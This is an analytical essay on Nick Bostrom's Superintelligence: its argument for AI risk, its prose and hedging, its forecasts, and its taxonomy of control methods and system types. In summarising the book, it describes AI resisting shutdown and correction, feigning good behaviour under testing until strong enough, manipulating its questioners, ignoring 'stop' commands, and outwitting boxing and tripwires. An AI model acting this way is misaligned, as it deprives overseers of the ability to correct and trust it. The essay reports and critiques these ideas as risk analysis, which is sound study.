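# The Prose of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and How It Argues for AI Risk

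## The 2014 book, its argument and the prose of analytic philosophy

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about what may happen if people build machines much more intelligent than themselves. Its best-known conclusion is that such machines could easily cause human extinction. The book has fifteen chapters. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 3 July 2014 (Oxford Martin School, 2014), and the American edition followed on 1 September. Bostrom was then a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded at the university.

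Few of the book's main claims were new. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death, had been arguing about superintelligent machines on mailing lists since the 1990s, and bloggers took up the subject in the 2000s. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that Bostrom's contribution was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas".

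### The argument in outline

Without its qualifications, the case runs like this:

1. Machines may one day surpass human beings in general intelligence.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly the human level, its further rise may be very fast.
3. The project that gets there first may gain enough power to control the world.
4. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
5. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and people may be in the way.
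6. So people must work out how to control such a machine before they build one.

By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly outperforms human beings in virtually every domain of interest (p. 22). He considers several routes to it: artificial intelligence proper, the simulation of a scanned human brain in software, genetic selection, brain implants, better-organised networks of people. With several routes open, the odds improve that at least one leads somewhere. He gives no date. The preface goes no further than "somewhat likely" for this century (p. vii), and a reader who thinks even that too early can still accept the rest of the argument. (Bostrom now writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".)

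The argument depends more on how fast the transition to superintelligence happens than on when it happens. At some point a machine may do most of the work of improving itself, and each improvement would then make it better at finding the next. "Intelligence explosion" refers to this feedback and to the short period in which it could take a system from modest abilities to radical superintelligence (p. 29). Bostrom concedes that the base rate for such a sudden change is zero, since nothing like it has happened outside myth and religion (p. 65), but he still thinks a slow transition is improbable.

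A fast rise to superintelligence would favour whichever project starts first. In one of Bostrom's worked examples, two rival projects start six months apart (pp. 82–83). Each needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the machine drives its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, while the follower, which starts in month six, doesn't reach even the self-improvement point until month fifteen. Bostrom thinks this gap would let the leader permanently disable its rivals. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78). A six-month lead is within the range of the six twentieth-century technology races he tabulates, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, in which the runner-up arrived between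 one and sixty months late (p. 80).

This is probably the part of the case most open to objection. Bostrom himself expects that if the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time (p. 82). In that case, one machine's goals would not necessarily determine what happens to everyone else.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (p. 107). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could have all of that and devote it to counting grains of sand. Many people expect a very intelligent being to be wise, or at least not absurd. Martin Tornberg, a reader commenting under Oxford University Press' September 2014 interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, objected that no superhuman intelligence would set out to maximise the production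 of paperclips, because that is not even a remotely intelligent goal. The thesis is Bostrom's answer to this kind of objection. Perhaps such a machine would not deserve the name "rational", but Bostrom does not mind conceding the word, since the machine's effect on the world would be the same.

Bostrom introduces the danger with the instrumental convergence thesis (p. 109). Whatever an agent's final goal, it is usually more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could therefore endanger people without any malice. In the interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom says it would have reason to eliminate people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use.

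Bostrom argues that testing a machine in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well would fail as a precaution, because a hostile machine clever enough to understand its position would also behave well until it no longer needed to (pp. 116–119). No one could correct its goals later either, once it had a decisive advantage and a reason to resist. What he calls the control problem must therefore be solved beforehand, and the solution must work in the first system to become superintelligent (p. 129). Bostrom spends much of the second half of the book on candidate solutions and their defects.

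### Register and the habits of analytic prose

A register is the variety of language a writer adopts for a setting, such as a journal article, a manifesto or a blog post. Bostrom has written in several, and a claim can stay much the same from one register to another. In *Superintelligence* he sketches a case for regarding existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence" (p. 115). "Existential" here covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Two months after publication, Oxford University Press asked him whether the future would be like *Terminator*. He thought it far more likely that "nothing unusual happens until all of a sudden we are all dead". He had earlier written "Turn your biggest gun on aging, and fire" in a 2008 essay against death, which Khatchadourian quotes and which is written in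 the style of a manifesto.

*Superintelligence* is written mostly in the register of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking philosophy departments, which prizes definition, distinction and explicit argument. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, a lecture from 2000, the British philosopher Bernard Williams says the tradition places special emphasis on offering arguments and expressing oneself clearly. He adds that neither is unique to philosophy, since historians do both. Analytic prose is easier to recognise by its working habits, which appear throughout Bostrom's book.

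Bostrom usually defines a term before his argument depends on it. He defines superintelligence on page 22, calls the definition tentative, and lists what it leaves open (how the intellect works, whether it is conscious). He then applies it to the chess program Deep Fritz, which does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. The procedure is a little laborious, but it gives critics a specific definition to dispute and stops readers from basing their idea of superintelligence on films.

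Bostrom also uses distinctions to separate questions. He insists that how long a machine will take to reach the human level and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence "must be sharply distinguished" (p. 62). This lets someone be agnostic about the first question and still hold a firm view on the second. On his website, Bostrom describes his general method as carving out the parts of a problem on which one can make progress, then returning for the others. He thinks this has led people who have read only some of the parts to mistake him for a "gung-ho transhumanist" or for an opponent of AI.

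The arguments are openly conditional. The passage that brings the whole case together (pp. 115–116) sets out three premises, labelled "first", "second" and "third": the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, its goals need not resemble human ones, and most goals would lead it to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom then concludes that extinction could easily follow, and immediately admits to "some loose ends in this reasoning". Because he states the premises separately, a reader who expects a slow transition can see exactly which one to reject.

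Bostrom uses thought experiments where he has no real cases to cite. He asks the reader to compare the brains of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill (p. 105) to challenge the assumption that a clever machine would want roughly what clever people want. The two seem about as different as people can be, yet an observer might not be able to tell whose brain was whose. He concludes that human minds form a tiny cluster among all possible minds, and that intuitions based on human minds are a poor guide to other kinds. The example gives good reason to doubt the assumption, but no evidence about what any actual machine would want.

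Bostrom raises and answers objections within the text. After he describes a machine that pursues the goal "make us happy" by putting electrodes into people's brains, an imaginary reader objects: "But wait! This is not what we meant!" (p. 121). Bostrom replies that the machine may understand what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make them happy, so what they meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. For instance, it could pretend to care about what they meant until it is strong enough to stop. He also answers objections that specialists might raise, such as by saying that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on the theory of motivation associated with David Hume, which holds that reason alone cannot move anyone to act (p. 107).

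The book's tone is mostly even. An interviewer for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, introducing *Letter from Utopia*, a conversation about the book, admired its "lucid prose calmly outlining unprecedented urgencies". But the book opens with a fable about sparrows and ends with an image of children playing with a bomb, and Khatchadourian noticed "moments of messianic urgency" in between.

### Williams's complaint

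Philosophers themselves have doubts about this way of writing. Williams complained that many analytic texts, including his own, seek "precision by total mind control". Writers in this style constantly tell readers how to interpret them and try to prevent every misunderstanding, including those "that would occur only to the malicious or the clinically literal-minded". Williams had nothing against considering objections, but it puzzled him that philosophers leave them all in the finished text. He blamed the combative way philosophers teach, which gives their students a "nit-picking superego", and the peculiar demands of the doctoral thesis and academic promotion.

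Parts of *Superintelligence* fit the description closely. In the preface, Bostrom asks readers to "resist the temptation to instantaneously misunderstand each new idea" (p. viii), a plain instruction on how to read the book. Before stating the orthogonality thesis, he concedes that a very stupid system might be unable to hold very complex goals, and that an intelligent machine with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long (p. 107). He notes that neither point affects the argument.

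Still, Bostrom had a better excuse than most. Williams had in mind philosophers writing for other philosophers, who usually get the point, whereas Bostrom was writing partly for people who got their idea of dangerous AI from films. The misunderstandings he guarded against were real. Tornberg's comment about paperclips, made in good faith, contains the mistake that Bostrom tries to prevent on page 107.

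Williams also tentatively suggested that the style can mimic scientific procedure, so that philosophers who fuss enough over qualifications and counter-examples persuade themselves that they are following "the philosophical equivalent of a biochemical protocol". That worry is harder to dismiss for a book about machines that nobody had built or could experiment on.

### How Bostrom came to write this way

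Bostrom was born Niklas Boström in Helsingborg in 1973. In 1989 he came across an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library. He read Nietzsche and Schopenhauer in a forest clearing and wrote poetry. His training in precision came later, as a graduate student in Stockholm. There, according to Khatchadourian, he studied the work of W. V. Quine, an American analytic philosopher who wrote on the difficult relation between language and reality. His adviser scribbled "not clear" throughout the margins of his papers and gave him almost no other feedback, which Bostrom thinks did him good. In 1995 he wrote a poem as a farewell to his earlier self, about a brave general who oversleeps, rides hard after his departed troops, hears a jet overhead and understands that he is obsolete.

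By 1996 Bostrom was a graduate student at the London School of Economics and had joined an online discussion list run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of libertarian transhumanists who hoped to end disease and death with the help of superintelligent machines. He then founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce. It was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropy Institute. The usual founding date is 1998, though Khatchadourian's chronology implies 1997. Bostrom was now writing in two registers, with approachable statements of transhumanist values for the public and a doctoral thesis for his examiners.

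Bostrom's doctoral thesis, for which he received his degree in 2000, centred on the Doomsday Argument. In that argument, each person reasons as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Someone alive today would be improbably early in the sequence if humanity had a vast future, but not if it died out soon, so being alive now is supposed to count as evidence for an early end. Bostrom considers the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason". Working on it was still good practice for *Superintelligence*, because the argument reaches an alarming conclusion about extinction from hardly any data, and the result depends on the exact wording of the assumptions. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's advisers respected him, seldom agreed with him and mostly left him alone.

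While living in London, Bostrom also tried stand-up comedy to learn to communicate, and some of that deadpan humour survives in the book. After a teaching post at Yale and a fellowship at Oxford, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. The institute began with three researchers, grew to about fifty and closed in 2024. In its early years, when most AI researchers still regarded an intelligence explosion as a remote prospect, Bostrom was writing a large book there about existential risks of every kind, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing while the others began to seem less compelling to him, and eventually he pasted it into a new file.

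## Hedging words and where they fall

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he has encumbered the text with "an unsightly smudge" of qualifiers, and he lists eight: "possibly", "might", "may", "could well", "it seems", "probably", "very likely" and "almost certainly" (p. viii). He adds that he placed each one carefully and deliberately.

In linguistics, a hedge is a word that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, and a booster, such as "certainly" or "unquestionably", is one that strengthens it. Bostrom says he chose his hedges one by one, so it is fair to ask which claims he hedges.

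### Words, conditionals and a general admission

A hedging word qualifies only the claim it appears in. When Bostrom calls superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face" (p. vii), the "probably" doesn't qualify the sentences around it.

A conditional protects a writer differently, by committing him only to the link between the condition and what follows from it. When Bostrom writes "If some day we build machine brains that surpass human brains" (p. vii), he doesn't claim that anyone will build them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that such machines will exist, and a 90% chance that they will become very powerful if they do. That reader should put the probability of very powerful machines at only 9%. A reader who forgets the condition would put it at 90%, which is ten times too high.

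Bostrom is careful to use "would" for outcomes that depend on a condition. He writes "Our fate would be sealed" rather than "will be sealed". But the condition just before that sentence begins with "once" instead of "if", and some critics object to this drift from "if" to "when".

Bostrom makes his broadest hedge near the end of the preface: "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" (p. viii). In an endnote he jokingly adds, "I don't know which ones" (p. 261). The position is respectable. In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described it as the paradox of the preface, in which an author has good reason to believe every statement in a book and equally good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. If a book makes a hundred independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all hundred are right is about 0.6%.

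Bostrom reasonably says that his local qualifiers are not enough without this admission. A hedge can only mark doubt about a statement in the book, and he thinks it likely that he has missed considerations that would invalidate "some or all of my conclusions". But the admission lowers confidence in everything by an unknown amount, which leaves the structure of the argument unchanged and gives readers no way to apply it. They can't tell, for example, whether to lower their confidence in the orthogonality thesis by 5% or by half.

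### Two passages, hedge by hedge

The preface covers most of the book's case in 245 words, from "If some day we build machine brains" to "we don't know for sure" (p. vii). This passage contains nine hedges and one booster, counting a word or phrase as a hedge only where it expresses doubt about whether something is or will be true. The count excludes "would", which belongs to the conditionals, "could" where it refers to an ability, and words of degree such as "very".

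| Subject of the sentences, in order | Words | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How powerful the machine becomes | 22 | "could" | none |
| On whom the fate of our species depends | 33 | none | none |
| People's advantage as the builders | 34 | none | "certainly" |
| How hard control is | 29 | "looks", "looks like" | none |
| What an unfriendly machine would do | 20 | none | none |
| How important the challenge is | 52 | "possibly", "probably" | none |
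| When it might happen | 55 | "might", "seems", "somewhat likely", "don't know for sure" | none |

Bostrom hedges the timing of the breakthrough and some of its consequences, such as how powerful the machine becomes, but he states other consequences flatly. He uses four hedges in the 55 words about when the breakthrough might come and none in the 53 words about who decides humanity's fate and what an unfriendly machine would do.

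Bostrom writes that superintelligence "could become very powerful", but he drops the "could" in the next sentence, where the fate of our species "would depend" on it, as the fate of gorillas depends on us. Strictly, if the machine only could become very powerful, then our fate only could depend on it. The slip is small, but the rest of the passage relies on the stronger version.

The opening of chapter 8, up to the sentence that ends in human extinction (pp. 115–116), is a better test of whether Bostrom hedges only dates and feasibility, since it has nothing about timing. Its 528 words, excluding headings, include fourteen hedges and three boosters. Bostrom hedges every premise: the first superintelligence "might well get" a decisive advantage, and it "may have" some random or very simple final goal. He also hedges the conclusion, that the outcome "could easily" be extinction. He mixes in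 unhedged statements, such as "Its goals would then determine how humanity's cosmic endowment will be used" (p. 115).

In both passages, Bostrom hedges whether a condition will hold, then states without hedging what follows if it does. A philosopher would call that good practice, but the unhedged statements tend to be short and vivid. "Our fate would be sealed" is easier to remember than the qualifications.

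Bostrom mostly uses boosters for his safer claims. In "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources" (p. 116), he hedges the claim about threats and boosts the one about resources, which nobody would dispute. Likewise, he writes in the preface that people would "certainly" have strong reason to build a machine that protects human values. Even the strong verb "entails" (p. 116) introduces the modest claim that we cannot blithely assume a machine calculating pi would leave us alone. The exception is his remark that building a pi-calculating machine is "in fact technically a lot easier" than building one with humane goals. That claim is substantive, and he leaves the argument for it to later chapters.

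Sometimes Bostrom hedges every claim in a sentence. At the end of chapter 1, he uses nine hedges in an 84-word sentence about what surveys of AI experts show, and he is as tentative there about extinction as about dates (p. 21). He writes that human-level machines have a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, that they "might perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence, and that a wide range of outcomes, including extinction, "may have a significant chance" of occurring.

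### The counts beside other academic writing

In *Disciplines and Discourses*, the applied linguist Ken Hyland counted hedges and boosters in 240 research articles, thirty from each of eight disciplines. He searched 1.4 million words for a list of expressions and checked each instance in context.

| Text | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, preface passage | 36.7 | 4.1 |
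| Bostrom, opening of chapter 8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Philosophy articles | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Sociology articles | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| Biology articles | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics articles | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Mechanical engineering articles | 8.2 | 5.0 |

Hyland attributes the gap between disciplines to how much readers already agree on. Physicists share methods and background, so they need to hedge their results less. Philosophers have fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they must leave room for other views. In *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles*, Takimoto also found that philosophers use many hedges and boosters and natural scientists use few.

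In these two passages Bostrom hedges more densely than the average philosophy article and about three times as densely as the average physics article. The exact figures are not very reliable. In a passage of 245 words, adding or removing one hedge changes the rate by about four per thousand words, and counting every "would" as a hedge would raise the two rates to 61 and 38. Hyland also used his own list of expressions, so his counts are not directly comparable. Both passages are about the future, where hedging is to be expected. On page 15, where Bostrom describes the translation and speech-recognition software of his day, he hardly hedges at all, so the rate for the whole book must be lower.

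Bostrom hedges like a philosopher but uses fewer boosters. Philosophers use more boosters than any other group in Hyland's sample, and one told him that being seen to believe your own arguments is "what gives you credibility". At their rate, Bostrom's 773 words would contain seven or eight boosters. They contain four, which is closer to the rate in physics. The count is very small, but it fits the calm that reviewers noticed.

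### What readers take "likely" to mean

Careful placement helps only if readers understand the words as Bostrom meant them, and he doesn't say what numbers he had in mind. Two datasets give the numbers other people attach to such words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several decades of human ratings into one table to compare people with language models. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a number on each of nineteen phrases, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the medians and spread of their answers. Neither dataset includes all eight of Bostrom's qualifiers, so the nearest equivalent stands in for any that are missing.

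| Bostrom's qualifier | Pooled average | Quiz median, with the range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| possibly | 38% | no equivalent |
| might | no equivalent | 40% (15–60%) |
| may | 50% | 40% (20–60%) |
| could well | 47% ("could be") | 40% (15–60%) ("could happen") |
| it seems | 59% | no equivalent |
| probably | 68% ("probable") | 75% (60–85%) ("probable") |
| very likely | 85% | 90% (75–95%) ("highly likely") |
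| almost certainly | 92% ("almost certain") | 95% (90–99%) ("almost certain") |

People agree fairly well about what "almost certain" means, but not about words in the middle of the probability scale. They also don't distinguish between "may", "might" and "could", which all have a median of 40%, so readers won't see the difference if a writer deliberately chooses one over another. This matters for Bostrom because those three words make up ten of the 23 hedges in the two passages, while "very likely" and "almost certainly" don't appear in either.

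A worse problem with weak hedges is that they can suggest a higher probability than the author has argued for. "The machine may have a random final goal" can mean only that nobody has ruled it out, and philosophers often use "may" in that sense. Many readers will take it to mean a probability of something like 40 or 50%.

Context also changes what a hedging word means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, states in its reports that "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probabilities the IPCC intended. In every sample, their estimates were much closer to 50% than the intended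 values. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports that only about a quarter of British and Australian estimates fell within the official ranges, even though participants could look them up.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people with sentences from American intelligence reports and found that they took "likely" to mean 73% on average. In an earlier experiment with climate sentences, the average was 54%. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that ten out of nineteen professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one thought an avalanche was "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would slide. Perhaps 8% does count as likely when the event is rare and can kill you. We don't know which of these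 interpretations a reader will apply to a book about human extinction.

Wintle and colleagues found that printing the intended range in brackets after each term raised the overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones from 32% to 66%. Bostrom could have given such ranges for his main claims, and at one point he comes close to arguing for this. In a note on expert forecasts, he writes that refusing to give explicit probabilities would not remove the problem of knowledge but "would just hide it from view" (p. 265).

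### Multiplying the steps

Vague words matter more in an argument with several steps. Take four of them: people build a superintelligence, it gains a decisive advantage, its goals leave no room for human welfare, and in pursuing those goals it wipes people out. Give each step a probability of 0.7, roughly what "likely" means to most readers, and treat the steps as independent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

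An argument that needs four "likely" steps can have an unlikely conclusion, and the probability depends heavily on how the reader interprets "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of answers for "likely" ran from 60% to 85%. Four steps at 60% each give the conclusion a probability of 13%, and four at 85% give it 52%.

When a statement contains several probability terms, listeners tend to average them rather than multiply them, according to earlier research that Duan and colleagues cite. Bostrom puts three such terms into one sentence on page 116, where the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have inhuman goals and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. With the pooled figures for "may", "could be" and "likely", the average is 54% and the product is 15%. ("Could easily" is presumably stronger than "could be", so both numbers are a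 little low.) A reader who averages will think the whole scenario is about as probable as its parts.

The figure of 0.24 is no better founded, however, because the steps may not be independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The steps can share causes. A sudden rise in machine intelligence, for example, would make a decisive advantage more likely and leave people less time to notice and correct bad goals. If a sudden rise and a slow one are equally probable, and each step has a probability of 0.95 in the sudden case and 0.45 in the slow case, every step still averages 0.7. But the whole chain has a probability of 0.81 in the sudden case and 0.04 in the slow case, for an average of 0.43.

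Dependence can also work in the other direction. People may try harder to control the machines as they become more obviously powerful, so success at the first step could make failure at the third less likely. If we know only that each of four steps has an overall probability of 0.7, the probability that all four happen could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

Bostrom doesn't multiply the probabilities of his steps or discuss why, but the text suggests some reasons. Most of his premises are already conditional, so a reader would first have to work out what each hedge assumes. He also says that the first superintelligence may have a random goal "absent a special effort" (p. 116), which makes the third step depend on what people decide to do, possibly after reading his book. "Default outcome" likewise has to be read as what happens without such an effort, which need not be the most probable outcome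 overall. Finally, the product would give the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and the probabilities of the other routes would have to be added.

These are good reasons for not printing 0.24 but weaker ones for printing no number at all, since he reports that the experts in his surveys put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome at 17% on average (p. 265). He also says that he expects extreme outcomes, good or bad, somewhat more than they do (p. 20), though he doesn't say how much more.

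### "Substantially worse"

Bostrom concedes that his book is "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading", but he thinks the alternative views in the literature are "substantially worse" (p. viii). They include what he calls the default view, or "null hypothesis", that we can safely or reasonably ignore superintelligence for now.

Bostrom can consistently call his account of the future probably wrong and still the best available. A detailed account might have a 20% chance of being broadly right while each rival has 5%. But the preface contains no such comparison. The only hedge is "I think", and Bostrom neither names the rivals nor says what would make one view worse than another. His verdict on the whole literature is therefore an opinion, which the reader has to take on trust or check against the rest of the book.

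The claim that it would be foolish to ignore the subject concerns what to do, and it might hold even if the detailed story in chapter 8 were wrong at every step. To reject the default view, Bostrom needs only a moderate chance of disaster, very high stakes, and some useful work that could begin early. He makes roughly this weaker case at the end of chapter 1, where he says the surveys at the very least suggest "the topic is worth a closer look" (p. 21).

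Sceptics can reply that by using the term "null hypothesis", which in statistics means the view one keeps until the evidence rules it out, Bostrom admits that many people think the burden of proof is on him. They can add that many different futures would bear out the default view. Progress might stall for a century, safe methods might emerge from ordinary engineering, or early work might prove useless because nobody could yet tell what the machines would be like. The last possibility was the most serious objection in 2014. It casts doubt on whether there was much to gain by working on the subject so early, though it does not show that ignoring it was safe.

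### Two forecasts in December 2026

In the preface, Bostrom comes closest to giving a date when he writes, "It seems somewhat likely that it will happen sometime in this century" (p. vii). The second "it" is less clear than one would expect from him. Grammatically, it refers to "a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", and on that reading the forecast has already come true, but most readers take it to mean superintelligence.

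In the pooled ratings of Duan and colleagues, "somewhat likely" means 59%, which was a fair summary of the evidence in the book. Experts in Bostrom's combined sample gave a 90% chance of human-level machines by 2075 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of that (pp. 19–20). Multiplying these gives about a two-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2105. He thought the experts had put too little weight on both a late arrival of human-level machines and a quick step from there to superintelligence, and correcting for these would shift the estimate in roughly opposite directions.

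Today 59% looks too low. In 2014 Bostrom could write that essentially all systems in use were narrow, able to do one kind of thing (p. 16). By December 2026 a single model can hold a conversation on almost any subject, often finish a piece of software that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Such a model still doesn't greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, but 74 years of the century are left. Anyone who stays at 59% has to believe there is about a 40% chance that progress will stall, or that people or some disaster will stop it, for the rest of the century.

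Bostrom also expected slower progress in Go than occurred. In his table of game-playing programs, which begins on page 12, he wrote that if Go programs kept improving at the same rate they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, less than two years after the book was published. A blogger's collection, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, introduces the sentence with "Eighteen months ago". The forecast was not strictly false, because the rate of improvement changed and "might" rules nothing out. Hedges like these make it hard to call a forecast wrong, even when it is off by a factor of about five.

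The other forecast is about language. Many people at the time thought that fully understanding it was an "AI-complete" problem, as hard as building general intelligence itself. On this view, Bostrom writes, anyone who built a machine that understood natural language as well as an adult would "in all likelihood" have matched all other human abilities already, or be "but a very short step from such a general capability" (p. 14). He contrasts this with chess, which people had once expected to require general intelligence but turned out to need only a fairly simple special-purpose program.

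Whether the forecast has held up depends on what counts as understanding. If it is enough to hold a sensible conversation and answer questions about a text, language models reached that point some years ago, when they still could not do everything else. OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote fluent prose when it appeared in November 2022, but it was unreliable at arithmetic and could not do a day's programming on its own. Four years later the best models can do both. Whether that is a very short step is a matter of taste, though four years is not long for a field that dates from the 1950s.

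The bar is higher if understanding means grasping everything that an adult grasps, including what a speaker implies and how sure the speaker is. Duan and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, and found that they often used "possible" for answers in which they had considerably more confidence than a person using the word would. But the higher the bar, the less Bostrom's sentence predicts, because a machine that understood everything people say on any subject would already have most of general intelligence by definition. On the easier reading, he was right about what mattered most. Unlike work on chess, training on text gave the models abilities in many other areas, and researchers built much of the later progress on those abilities.

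## Classifications, formulas and endnotes

Bostrom organises whole chapters by sorting possibilities into named classes. In chapter 9, for instance, he starts from the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent machine, and asks what control would consist of. He distinguishes capability control, which limits what the machine can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He divides each family into four methods, defines them and discusses their weaknesses (pp. 129–143), and lists all eight in a table.

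His main classifications are these:

| What Bostrom classifies | Labels | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Paths to superintelligence | AI, whole brain emulation (a scanned brain run as software), biological cognition (people made cleverer, for instance by genetic selection), brain–computer interfaces, networks and organisations | 22–51 |
| Forms of superintelligence | speed (a faster mind), collective (many minds working together), quality (a mind that thinks better) | 52–58 |
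| Takeoff, the rise from human level to superintelligence | slow, moderate, fast | 62–65 |
| Capability control | boxing (confinement), incentives, stunting (limits on the machine's abilities), tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown) | 129–138 |
| Motivation selection | direct specification (goals or rules written out in full), domesticity (goals of limited scope), indirect normativity (a procedure for working out the goals), augmentation (making an already decent mind cleverer) | 138–143 |
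| Types of system | oracle, genie, sovereign, tool | 145–158 |

Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* reviews the book alongside two others in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. She finds that Bostrom demands more thought from the reader than the other two authors but provides "a strong framework with which to organize that thought". She also credits him with a vocabulary that lets both sides of the debate address the same questions. This is useful because people who disagree about whether confinement would work can now argue about boxing, a defined method, instead of about whether machines are frightening.

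A long list doesn't always help the argument in the same way, though. Extra paths to superintelligence strengthen it, since only one has to work. With control methods, Bostrom argues that control is hard by finding faults in each one, and this is convincing only if the list leaves out nothing important. In his synopsis he doesn't claim that his eight methods are all there are. He does allow that people could combine them, and in a note he warns against expecting too much from that, because a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket still loses water (p. 284). (This is a little unfair to buckets. Two that leak in different ways do lose water more slowly.)

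The boundaries between classes are also less exact than their labels make them seem. On page 64 a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one lasts months or years, so a takeoff of three weeks has no label. On page 78 Bostrom counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow. The inconsistency does little harm to the argument, but the categories are not based on measurements.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

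Chapter 10 begins with two things people say when they first hear about the control problem: "Just build a question-answering system!" and "Just build an AI that is like a tool rather than an agent!" (p. 145). Bostrom names both proposals, groups them with two other types of system, and calls the four types "castes".

An oracle is a machine that answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle for arithmetic, but Bostrom uses "oracle" without a qualifier only for a machine that is superintelligent in every domain. Such a machine needs careful design even though it seems harmless. If its goal were to be accurate on every question it will ever receive, it would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. He therefore suggests an oracle that answers a single question, using a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps, and then terminates. To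 ask another question, the operator resets the machine and runs it again (p. 146).

An untrusted oracle could still be useful where answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs. When answers take a lot of work to check, Bostrom proposes checking a random sample (p. 147). If a tenth of the answers were false, thirty random checks would all come out right only about 4% of the time. But this method can't show whether answers that nobody can check are true, since a deceptive oracle could answer all the checkable questions truthfully.

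A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one (p. 148). Bostrom wants it to act on what the user meant, like a "super-butler", because a machine that took its orders literally might kill the user and everyone else. Saying "stop" may not work, because the genie will ignore a new command if carrying out the earlier one has become its final goal.

A sovereign is an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. Bostrom sees an advantage in this option, even though it sounds like the worst choice. An oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever operates it, whereas people could build a sovereign that favours nobody and resists later attempts to corrupt it (p. 150).

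A tool is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behavior" (p. 157). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in 2012 for building AI as a tool. Bostrom agrees that a spreadsheet has no wish to take over the world, but he objects that ordinary programming works only when the programmer already knows how to do the task. For harder tasks, the programmer has to define success and let the software search for a solution. A powerful enough search might find a solution that meets the definition but is disastrous. It might also produce a plan for carrying out the search that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt (p. 153).

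Bostrom supports his claim about unwanted solutions with experimental evidence (p. 154). Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The algorithm produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby personal computers and amplifying them into the required oscillation. The researchers at first concluded that the circuit should not work. The experiment is good evidence that a search can satisfy a test in ways its designers never considered, but it is no evidence that a search would try to get rid of them. Bostrom says that would take a far richer model of the world than any program then had.

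He compares the four types in a table (pp. 156–157), with a list of points beside each type. Arranged by topic instead, its main entries are as follows:

| Topic | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does boxing work? | fully applicable | partially | inapplicable | perhaps, depending on the design |
| Does domesticity work? | fully applicable | partially | mostly inapplicable | no entry |
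| Need to understand what people want | reduced | greater | great | no entry |
| Power for those in charge | great | great | potentially great, for the sponsor | no entry |
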